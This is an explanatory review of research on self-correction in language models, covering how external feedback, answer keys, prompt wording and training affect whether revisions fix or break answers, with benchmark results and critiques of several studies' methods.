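# Self-correction in language models with and without external feedback, and whether training can make it last once the feedback is gone

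## What self-correction is and where the signal to correct can come from

Self-correction in a language model is the revision of an answer that the same model gave earlier. Models often get a problem in arithmetic, programming or logic wrong on the first attempt and right on a later one. Sometimes the later attempt follows external feedback, such as a failed program test, a checker marking the answer wrong, or a person pointing out a bad step. Sometimes the model is only asked to look again. Researchers have compared these two situations by prompting models that were already trained, and have also trained models to correct themselves. External feedback is usually available during training but often missing afterwards, so the training work also has to address whether a model that learned to correct itself with feedback keeps doing so without it. Most of the experiments used small open models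 or models from 2023 to 2025, so their results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Policy, context and correction turns

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its context is the question plus everything written so far. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities (this is sampling), appends it and repeats. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores on what it does. The context is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. The policy depends on the model's weights, the numbers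 that training adjusts. Because sampling is random, the same model can give different answers to the same question, and it may answer correctly after a wrong attempt just by luck.

In a correction turn, someone asks the model to revise its earlier answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, divides self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response, though some methods skip the feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses one prompt for each stage. The model answers, then reviews its answer and writes down any problems, then answers the question again with that review in its context. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) also covers correction during training and partway through an answer, but a correction turn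 always starts from a complete answer.

Huang and colleagues introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for revising an answer with no information from outside the model about whether or where the answer is wrong. External feedback is information about the model's answer that comes from outside the model and is placed in its context. A correction turn is feedback-present if its context contains external feedback and feedback-absent otherwise.

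A neutrally worded request to revise can act as feedback if its timing depends on whether the answer was right. If an experimenter sends it only after wrong answers, the model never gets a chance to change a right one, and a model trained under that rule can learn that a request means an error. In one comparison, Huang and colleagues used an answer key this way, ending the loop as soon as the answer was right.

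### Detecting an error and repairing it

To correct an answer deliberately, a model has to notice that the answer is wrong and then produce a right one. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) analyzes a set-up in which a revision starts only when the model's confidence drops below a threshold. The fix rate, which is the share of wrong answers that become right after a correction turn, equals the share of wrong answers that trigger a revision times the share of those revisions that succeed. Similarly, the break rate, which is the share of right answers that become wrong, equals the share of right answers that trigger a revision times the share of those revisions that produce a wrong answer. A model that flags half of its wrong answers and repairs 40% of those has a fix rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

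Detection and correction are harder to measure separately than their product suggests. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and then used different prompts to test whether the models could detect and correct their wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 Turbo marked 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 45 of the 168. Claude 3 Haiku marked 15 of 148 as wrong and corrected 43. If a model had to detect an error before correcting it, it could not correct more errors than it detected. Haiku probably corrected many of its errors by solving the problem again, which is also Li's interpretation. The study is small and its models are old, but it gives a reason not to assume that a model recognised an error because it corrected the answer.

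### What each source reveals

The model itself is the source that is always available. It can reread its work and write a critique, which is verbal feedback on what is wrong or how to fix it. But that critique draws only on the model's weights and context. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of natural-language feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, its own review cannot supply the missing knowledge.

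An answer key provides a verdict, which is feedback only on whether the answer is right or wrong. This feedback is accurate, apart from mistakes in the key, but an answer key is the source least likely to be available in ordinary use, because someone who already has the right answer has little reason to ask a model for it.

Code tests show whether a program passes and usually also which test failed and the error message. They cover only the cases their writer thought of. Even an accurate error message doesn't determine what to change, because a mistake in one line can make the program stop at another, and the error can then be attributed to the wrong line. Tayal and colleagues describe this misattribution as the main way feedback from tools fails.

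A verifier is any program or model that judges an answer, such as a test suite or a second language model trained to mark solutions. A trained verifier can work without an answer key or tests, and it can return a verdict, a score or a full critique. It also makes mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into rejections of correct answers and acceptances of incorrect ones. In a correction turn, such mistakes can lead the model to revise a correct answer or keep an incorrect one.

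Feedback from a person can range from "no" to a worked solution, and the more it reveals, the less the model has to do. If a person correctly tells the model that its answer is wrong, the model no longer has to detect the error but still has to fix it. Tayal and colleagues give an example of more detailed feedback, "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4", which locates the error and provides most of the fix. Success after such feedback is therefore poor evidence that the model could have found the error alone.

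### The context and the reward

Outside information can reach a model through the context it reads or through the reward, a score that training uses to update the model's weights but that the model never reads. Information in the context can change the current answer but leaves the weights unchanged. A reward changes the weights, so it affects every later answer. Tayal and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent, a model that repairs software by writing changes and running tests. The agent reads the test output and revises its patch. Its developers later train the model on the successful and failed attempts, so the same test results also change the weights.

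The form of training that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named. In this method, a checking function replaces a learned model of human preferences. A response earns a fixed reward if the function finds it correct and zero otherwise. Many versions use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem and calculates an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong,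 every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the model learns nothing from the problem in that step.

A verifier's reward can thus train a model without its verdicts ever appearing in the model's context. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question. It rewarded final answers that matched a key, code that passed test cases, and responses that kept to the required format. The model began to check its work and try other approaches within a single response, and its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That gain includes everything the model learned about solving such problems, so it doesn't show how much came from correcting errors.

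A right-or-wrong reward can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally. Clay and colleagues showed this by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so after a plateau of 40 training steps, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% did not learn it. A denser reward, with partial credit for coming close, can overcome this limit. The same limit should apply to correction turns, because if a model rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one, a right-or-wrong reward has little to reinforce. External feedback in the context may help by making successful revisions more frequent during training, although the model may then learn to revise in a way that depends on the feedback.

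That dependence comes partly from what the training examples contain. According to Tayal and colleagues, early work on learning from critiques trained models on the improved answer but left out the critique that led to it. Later methods kept the critique in the context, so the model learned how to turn a critique into a correction. They add that a model trained this way may also follow wrong critiques.

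### What a revision does to accuracy

Three numbers determine whether a round of correction turns helps. Let *a* be the first-attempt accuracy, the share of problems answered correctly before any correction turn, let *b* be the break rate and let *f* be the fix rate. Of the right answers a fraction 1 − *b* survives, and of the wrong answers a fraction *f* becomes right, so

accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

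Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the same equation in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, with other names for the terms. Take 100 problems with an initial accuracy *a* of 0.70, a break rate *b* of 0.10 and a fix rate *f* of 0.20. The model starts with 70 right answers and loses 7 of them. It fixes 6 of the 30 wrong ones and ends with 69, so accuracy falls to 0.69 even though the fix rate is twice the break rate. If a perfect verdict keeps the model from changing right answers, the break rate is zero and the 6 fixes remain. Accuracy then rises to 0.76, although the model is no better at repairing errors. A verdict may also raise the fix rate, because it points out wrong answers the model would otherwise have left alone.

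*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies this accounting to a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 to 195 right answers out of 200 with an answer key. The procedure never revised a right answer, so the break rate was zero by construction, and the gain came from fixing four of the nine errors. Without the key, accuracy fell in those experiments.

Revision raises accuracy when the fixes outnumber the breaks, that is, when (1 − *a*)*f* is larger than *ab*. The break-even condition is therefore

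*f*/*b* = *a*/(1 − *a*).

At *a* = 0.70, the fix rate has to be 2.33 times the break rate, but in the example it was only twice the break rate. The required ratio rises steeply with first-attempt accuracy. Reitich gives a ratio of 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. At 0.95, a break rate above 1 in 19 lowers accuracy even if the model fixes every error.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports very different changes in accuracy for two models with the same fix rate. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 381 of 1,089 wrong answers (35%) and broke 44 of 230 right ones (19%), which raised its accuracy by 25.5 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35% of its errors and broke only 5% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started at 89% and had few errors to fix. The smaller model's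 gain calls for some caution because its first-attempt accuracy was 17%, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 71% on the same test for an earlier model of that size and family. Something in the first-pass set-up probably lowered its first-attempt score, and some of the fixes may be answers that the scoring program could not read the first time.

Both rates change with the wording of the prompt. Yang and colleagues varied only the wording of their request to Llama3-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over three tests. When they simply asked the question again, the model broke 9% of its right answers and fixed 29% of its wrong ones. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered these rates to 4% and 15%, and one that urged criticism raised them to 32% and 49%. Such wording mostly makes a model more or less willing to change its answer. To fix more wrong answers without breaking more right ones,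 the model has to get better at telling the two apart or at repairing the wrong ones, which is what training aims for.

### Feedback in training and feedback in use

The benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* sorts correction methods into intrinsic, external and fine-tuned, where fine-tuned methods rely on further training. Studying whether self-correction lasts also requires knowing whether a fine-tuned model had feedback in its context during training and whether it has feedback there in later use. These two distinctions form a grid that covers only feedback in the context, so a verifier may compute the training reward in any row.

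| Correction turns in training | Feedback present in use | Feedback absent in use |
|---|---|---|
| Never contain feedback | The model meets a kind of information that its correction training lacked | Use matches training |
| Always contain feedback | Use matches training | The model has to manage without help that it always had |
| Sometimes contain feedback | Use matches part of the training | Use matches the other part of the training |

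The rows differ in the withholding rate, the share of training turns that omit feedback, which is 1 in the top row, 0 in the middle row and somewhere between in the bottom row. The baseline for both columns is a model with no training on correction turns. In the middle row, a gain that survives the loss of feedback would be internalisation, where a model learns to do without help what it could earlier do only with help in its context. The bottom right cell holds the central question. Training turns with feedback could produce successful revisions for the reward to strengthen, while turns without feedback require the model to find errors itself. The model might also learn two separate habits, correcting well when it gets feedback and leaving its answer alone when it doesn't.

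## Asking a model to review its answer, with and without the answer key

In 2023 several research groups reported that language models reasoned much better when prompted to review their own answers. Kim, Baldi and McAleer, for example, reported gains of about 7 percentage points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues pointed out that some of these experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. They reproduced the gains with the key, but the gains disappeared without it.

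### The same prompts with and without the key

Huang and colleagues tested the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and the models had to answer them from memory. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, GPT-4 answered a random 200 of each, and both answered 100 HotpotQA questions. The researchers used three prompts, and the one for the review read "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer". Each answer went through at most two rounds of review, which ended as soon as an answer was right if the answer key was used, but otherwise left the model to determine whether to keep its answer.

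| Accuracy (%) | First attempt | With key, up to two rounds | Without key, one round | Without key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

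Both models are long out of date, but the gap between the columns still shows how much the answer key contributed. For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, the gap was 48 points.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. It changed its answer on the other 330 or so, and ended with about 16 fewer right answers. With the key, the same prompts corrected about 111 of its 318 wrong answers. Without the key, a second round can undo a correction, so GPT-3.5 probably corrected no more than 111 answers in that run. Given the net loss of 16, it then made no more than about 127 of its 1,001 right answers wrong. On CommonSenseQA, it ended with about 415 fewer right answers. GPT-4 kept its answers more often, and ended with 13 fewer right answers on GSM8K, 4 fewer on CommonSenseQA and 6 fewer on HotpotQA.

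One GSM8K problem asks what a man spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. Asked to find problems with this answer, it recalculated the daily cost of $2.50 but multiplied it by 15 days instead of 30, and changed its answer to $37.50. A CommonSenseQA question asks what results from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person. The model correctly chose "puncture wound", then argued that fencing swords are usually blunt and switched to "competition". Huang and colleagues suggest that the model switched from right to wrong answers so often on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options tend to be somewhat relevant to the question, which makes it easy to argue for one of them.

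The prompt may have caused some of the damage, because it presupposes that the answer has problems. That is always true when the answer key limits review to wrong answers, but without the key it was false for three quarters of GPT-3.5's GSM8K answers. In a later version of their paper, Huang and colleagues therefore tried three wordings that were more neutral on GPT-4-Turbo and on Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. One told the model to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. After two rounds of review, GPT-4-Turbo had between 1 and 6 fewer correct answers out of 200 under every wording, a drop small enough to be chance. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the wording.

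A better prompt might still exist. Huang and colleagues reply that searching for one would draw on human judgement or labelled examples, so the result would no longer be intrinsic self-correction. That is a strict reading, since a prompt tuned on one set of questions could still be useful on new ones whose answers nobody knows. They also argue that the same effort could go into improving the first prompt, which needs one call to the model instead of three or five.

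They attribute this to the models being unable to judge whether their own reasoning was correct. *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) describes experiments that tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. The title of the underlying paper gives the result: "LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them!"

### How the stopping rule alone produces a gain

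To show how little a gain with the key proves, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's revisions with random guesses. The model answers a CommonSenseQA question once. If the key marks the answer wrong, a guesser picks one of the options not yet tried, and continues until it hits the right one. Four options remain after the model's wrong answer, so the first guess is wrong with probability 3/4, and the next is wrong with probability 2/3. The share of errors left after two guesses is

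3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

Blind guessing would fix half of each model's errors. It would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 75.8 + 24.2/2 = 87.9%, close to the 89.7% the model reached by reviewing its answers. It would raise GPT-4's accuracy from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% that model reached by reviewing. GPT-4's reviews fixed only 19% of its errors, probably because the model often repeated an option already known to be wrong. With four guesses, blind guessing would reach 100% accuracy without using the content of the questions.

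Questions without answer options are harder to guess correctly, but retrying wrong answers until the answer key marks them correct still raises accuracy. If each retry has an independent chance *p* of being right, *r* retries fix a share 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r* of the errors. With *p* = 0.1, that is 19% after two retries and 65% after ten.

Having a model revise only its wrong answers is legitimate when the same check will be available in use, as with a program that has to pass given tests. Even then, the gain comes from the model and the checker together. To show that the model can correct its own errors, an experimenter has to put right answers through the same revision as wrong ones.

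### Equal numbers of samples and equal instructions

Revision also requires extra calls to the model, and Huang and colleagues objected that earlier work had not given its baselines the same number of calls. Their example was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers before answering again. They ran it on the full GSM8K test set with three copies of GPT-3.5 and compared it with self-consistency, which samples several answers independently and takes the most common one.

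| Method | Responses per problem | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7 |
| Self-consistency | 3 | 82.5 |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2 |
| Self-consistency | 6 | 85.3 |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0 |
| Self-consistency | 9 | 88.2 |

Debate looks slightly better than voting when each method uses three copies of the model. If they are instead matched on the number of responses, voting wins by 2 points with six responses and by 5 with nine. Reading the other answers added nothing beyond what a simple vote provided, and the second round of debate did not help. The comparison covers one model and one test, but it shows that a gain over a single answer can come entirely from having more answers to choose from.

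The remaining objection concerns instructions that the model received only when revising. In Self-Refine, a method Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, a model criticises and rewrites its own output. One task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly state that all of them were required, but the model was asked at the feedback stage which ones were missing. Madaan and colleagues reported that coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67%, and Huang and colleagues, repeating the experiment with GPT-3.5, measured a rise from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to include all the words, coverage reached 81.8% in a single call. Adding the Self-Refine revision, at seven calls, lowered it to 75.1%.

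Kamoi and colleagues found a more obvious fault elsewhere in the same work. Some of the examples in the first prompt had wrong labels, but those in the revision prompt did not. After a weak first attempt, a revision can easily look like self-correction when it is only the first proper attempt at the task.

### Newer models and answers that are easy to check

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the literature up to 2024 and found no fair demonstration that a prompted model could correct itself on general tasks using only its own feedback. The exception was tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For instance, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question.

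Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this idea on five newer models, without an answer key or other outside information. Their clearest case was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. A valid assignment can be hard to find, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which require expert knowledge. The table gives accuracy before and after revision.

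| Accuracy (%) | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
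| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The last row shows Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and BBEH and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, a very different result from 2023.

The changes behind the averages differ greatly between tests. On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 42 of its 57 wrong answers and kept all 177 right ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, it corrected 51 wrong answers but changed 53 right ones to wrong ones. On HLE, it began with 22 right answers out of 200, changed 17 of them to wrong ones and corrected 22 of the 178 wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to lose. The HLE gain is therefore poor evidence that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, while the SAT result is what one would expect from a model that checks the clauses.

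Stav and colleagues had two language models score each of 23 BBEH tasks for how easily its answers could be checked and how much reasoning it required. Average gains from revision rose with both scores, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Revision raised accuracy by 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered it by 4 on film recommendations. The pattern is loose, since the two scoring models did not give the logic-grid puzzles especially high ratings for ease of checking, and the correlations were significant for only about half of the tested models individually.

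Revision produced mostly small gains in three word games. In Codenames, where one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate guess certain words, revision helped four models and hurt Claude Haiku 4.5. That model replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, so it was hardly choosing which clues to revise.

The objections of Huang and colleagues apply to this study too. It has no baseline with an equal number of calls, so part of the improvement may come just from a second attempt. The prompts also contain different instructions. On SAT, only the revision prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one. For the open BBEH questions, the first prompt described the model as a short-answer engine and requested an exact string or number, whereas the later prompts included instructions to examine the logic and write out the reasoning. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision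 prompts added no new information about the task, but an instruction to reason can raise accuracy without adding information. Repeating the test with the same reasoning and checking instructions in the first prompt would show how much of the gain remains.

### What models do with feedback when they get it

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared revision with and without feedback on newer models. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult user requests and made four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of error, such as a reversed condition in a program. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the faulty answers, once with simulated user feedback and once without. Gemini fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. Qwen fixed 42.7% without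 feedback and 77.9% with it.

A capable model can thus fix most errors of this kind on its own, and feedback helps the weaker model far more. Every answer contained an error, so these results measure only how often the models fixed errors. Neither model had written the answers it was revising, though Gemini had planted the errors. A third model judged the repairs and agreed well with human annotators on these examples.

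Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked Gemini to compare pairs of revisions by Qwen, only one of which had fixed the error. Gemini preferred the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. Errors that Gemini could not fix alone were apparently also harder for it to recognise, even with the corrected version next to them.

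Small models may be unable to explain their mistakes even when shown the correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and sports questions. When a model got a question wrong, it received its own reasoning and the correct answer, and had to write a hint that would lead it to the answer without revealing it. It then retried the question with the hint. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only questions they had got wrong.

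Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot find its mistake when shown the answer is unlikely to find it without the answer. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because writing a useful hint that hides the answer is a separate task, and a model could see its mistake and still write a bad hint. The 4.4 points are also a share of all questions, so they understate the share of errors fixed, especially for models that made few errors at first.

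A control experiment replaced the hint with a statement that the previous answer was wrong. This statement alone raised accuracy by 2.45 points on average, and the largest gains were mostly on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where it rules out an option. The control asked for only a final answer, while the hinted attempt included written reasoning, so the larger gain with hints (4.4 points) may not come from the hints themselves. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

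Larger models also fail to make full use of good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended reasoning) up to ten rounds to fix each wrong answer. After every failed attempt, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique using the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, for some tests, a complete worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the critique. The nine tests ranged from general knowledge to competition mathematics and multiplication of five-digit numbers.

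Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target, which Jiang and colleagues define as the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. The best models fell 15 to 25% short of the target on the 2024 AIME problems and 3 to 8% short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% accuracy when the task used the rules of base-16 arithmetic.

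The loop behind these results retries only wrong answers, so chance alone should have helped the models over ten rounds. A guesser that never repeated an answer would get any four-option question right within three retries. On multiple-choice tests, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong, much as GPT-4 seems to have done on CommonSenseQA.

Detailed feedback still helped much more than simply marking an answer wrong. Llama-4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with critiques from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA the difference was 10.6 points. AIME had only 30 problems that year, so the 26.7-point difference amounts to eight problems.

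To find out why errors persisted, Jiang and colleagues had a language model classify the problems that Claude still had wrong after ten rounds. On four tests, the classifier attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude failed to apply it. Faulty feedback accounted for at most 30.8%. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. The "feedback resistance" label doesn't explain the failure, though, because it would cover both a model that ignores a critique and one that understands it but cannot carry out the corrected step.

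Jiang and colleagues mostly failed to find a deeper cause for the persistent errors. Models that were more confident in their first answers were no less likely to correct them, and neither the familiarity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps explained which errors persisted. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone did not explain the difficulty. Making sampling more random helped little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried worked better, but accuracy stayed below the target. Jiang and colleagues consider further training the most promising remedy, but they lacked the resources to try it on models of this size.

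## The same error in a model's own answer and in a user's message

A model may leave a wrong answer unchanged because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Fourteen open models corrected the error much more often when it was in the user's message, so they often had the knowledge to correct it in their own answers but did not use it.

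### One error in two places

The simplest questions in the benchmark resemble "What is 1 + 1?" In one version, the user asks this and adds that the answer is 3. The model replies that this is incorrect and gives 2. In the other version, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" as the beginning of the model's reply. The model can continue from there, but it ends its reply without correcting the error. Neither version contains external feedback, because nothing in the context indicates that 3 is wrong.

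The blind-spot rate compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in the two versions:

blind-spot rate = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A rate of 0 means that the position of the error makes no difference, and a rate of 1 means that the model never recovers from the error in its own answer. Llama-3.1-8B solved 65.2% of one set of problems with the error in the user's message and 1.9% with the error in its own answer, a rate of 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.97. On harder problems it solved only 18.1% and 2.0%, but the rate was still 0.89. A model can therefore have a high rate even if it corrects few errors in either position.

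Tsui built three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions about sums, the alphabet and which of two numbers is larger, with answers that are off by one or reversed. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 problems, and for each one GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into a correct solution and carried it through to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder maths problems, with real errors made by another language model. The table gives the average accuracy of the fourteen models, which either were not trained for long reasoning or had long reasoning switched off.

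| Accuracy (%) | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in the model's answer | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Error in the model's answer, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

The blind-spot rate averaged 64.5%. Four of the models averaged 62.8% on logic puzzles and on tracking objects that people swap. Outsiders cannot write the beginning of a reply for most closed models, but Tsui could test two, and measured average rates of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Individual models differed widely. With the error in its own answer, Llama 4 Scout still got 97.6% of the trivial questions right, while Qwen3-14B got 0.4%.

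### What adding "Wait" shows

When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's answer, the blind-spot rate fell by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. One added word cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors but lacked something to start the correction.

However, the benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it cannot measure a break rate, and "Wait" becomes a hint that there is an error. The inserted answer also usually looks complete, so the model will most likely stop there unless "Wait" is added. When the error is in the user's message, the model always writes a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of the position in the conversation.

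In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to a correction turn by asking the model to check its reasoning in every version of the experiment. They inserted a false intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's reasoning. In some versions they then repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the model's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task on 30 problems each, using only problems where the model had not flagged the claim before being asked to check.

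Repeating the claim under an outside label made models explicitly reject it more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points in the 10 combinations with a significant effect. Repetition alone does not explain this, since for Qwen2.5-72B a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 points. Putting "Wait" before the claim in a user message usually did no better than the claim alone.

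Final answers changed much less, and the change was not significant. The models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the false one. With 30 problems per combination, Chen and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. Still, their result suggests that some of the accuracy gap in Self-Correction Bench arises because nobody asks the model to check.

### How rarely training data contains corrections

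Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that models imitate during fine-tuning. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. In five common datasets of instructions and answers, the median example contained no correction markers (words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm"). Two datasets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170. These counts are only a rough measure of self-correction, since "However" often corrects nothing and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers.

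Tsui's fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, its average blind-spot rate fell by 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own answer and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. Both changes lower the blind-spot rate, but the rise accounts for most of the reduction. More than 98% of the traces came from sources outside mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting errors rather than new mathematics. Tsui concludes from a control run that the corrections in the traces caused much of the effect, although the control data still included some rejection of wrong options.

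Tsui also looked for the difference inside two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text, and the same error produces different ones in the user's message than in the model's answer. Shifting Llama's activations in the direction of the average difference, towards the user-message side, raised accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works in another way.

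### A formal account based on growing errors

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation instead. It describes generation as a sequence of hidden states, the internal numbers that the model updates at each step. For each step, a matrix of derivatives describes how a small change in one state affects the next. The product of these matrices over all steps, *F*, describes how an early change affects the final state. The spectral radius ρ of *F* is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Under repeated application of *F*, a small change dies out if ρ is below 1 and can grow if ρ is above 1. The paper's main theorem is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

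Their evidence includes four text models.

| Model | Estimated ρ | Measured blind-spot rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.31 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.22 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.81 | 9.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 7.4 |

The two models with low rates were trained for reasoning, and the other two were not. Anything that such training changes could distinguish the two pairs equally well, so the table is not evidence for this explanation over one based on training data. Petrova and Vejsiu report similar figures for image and video generators. They also present 64.5% as the benchmark result for their own four models without any correction method, but that is the average for the original fourteen models. The four rates in the table average 35.7%.

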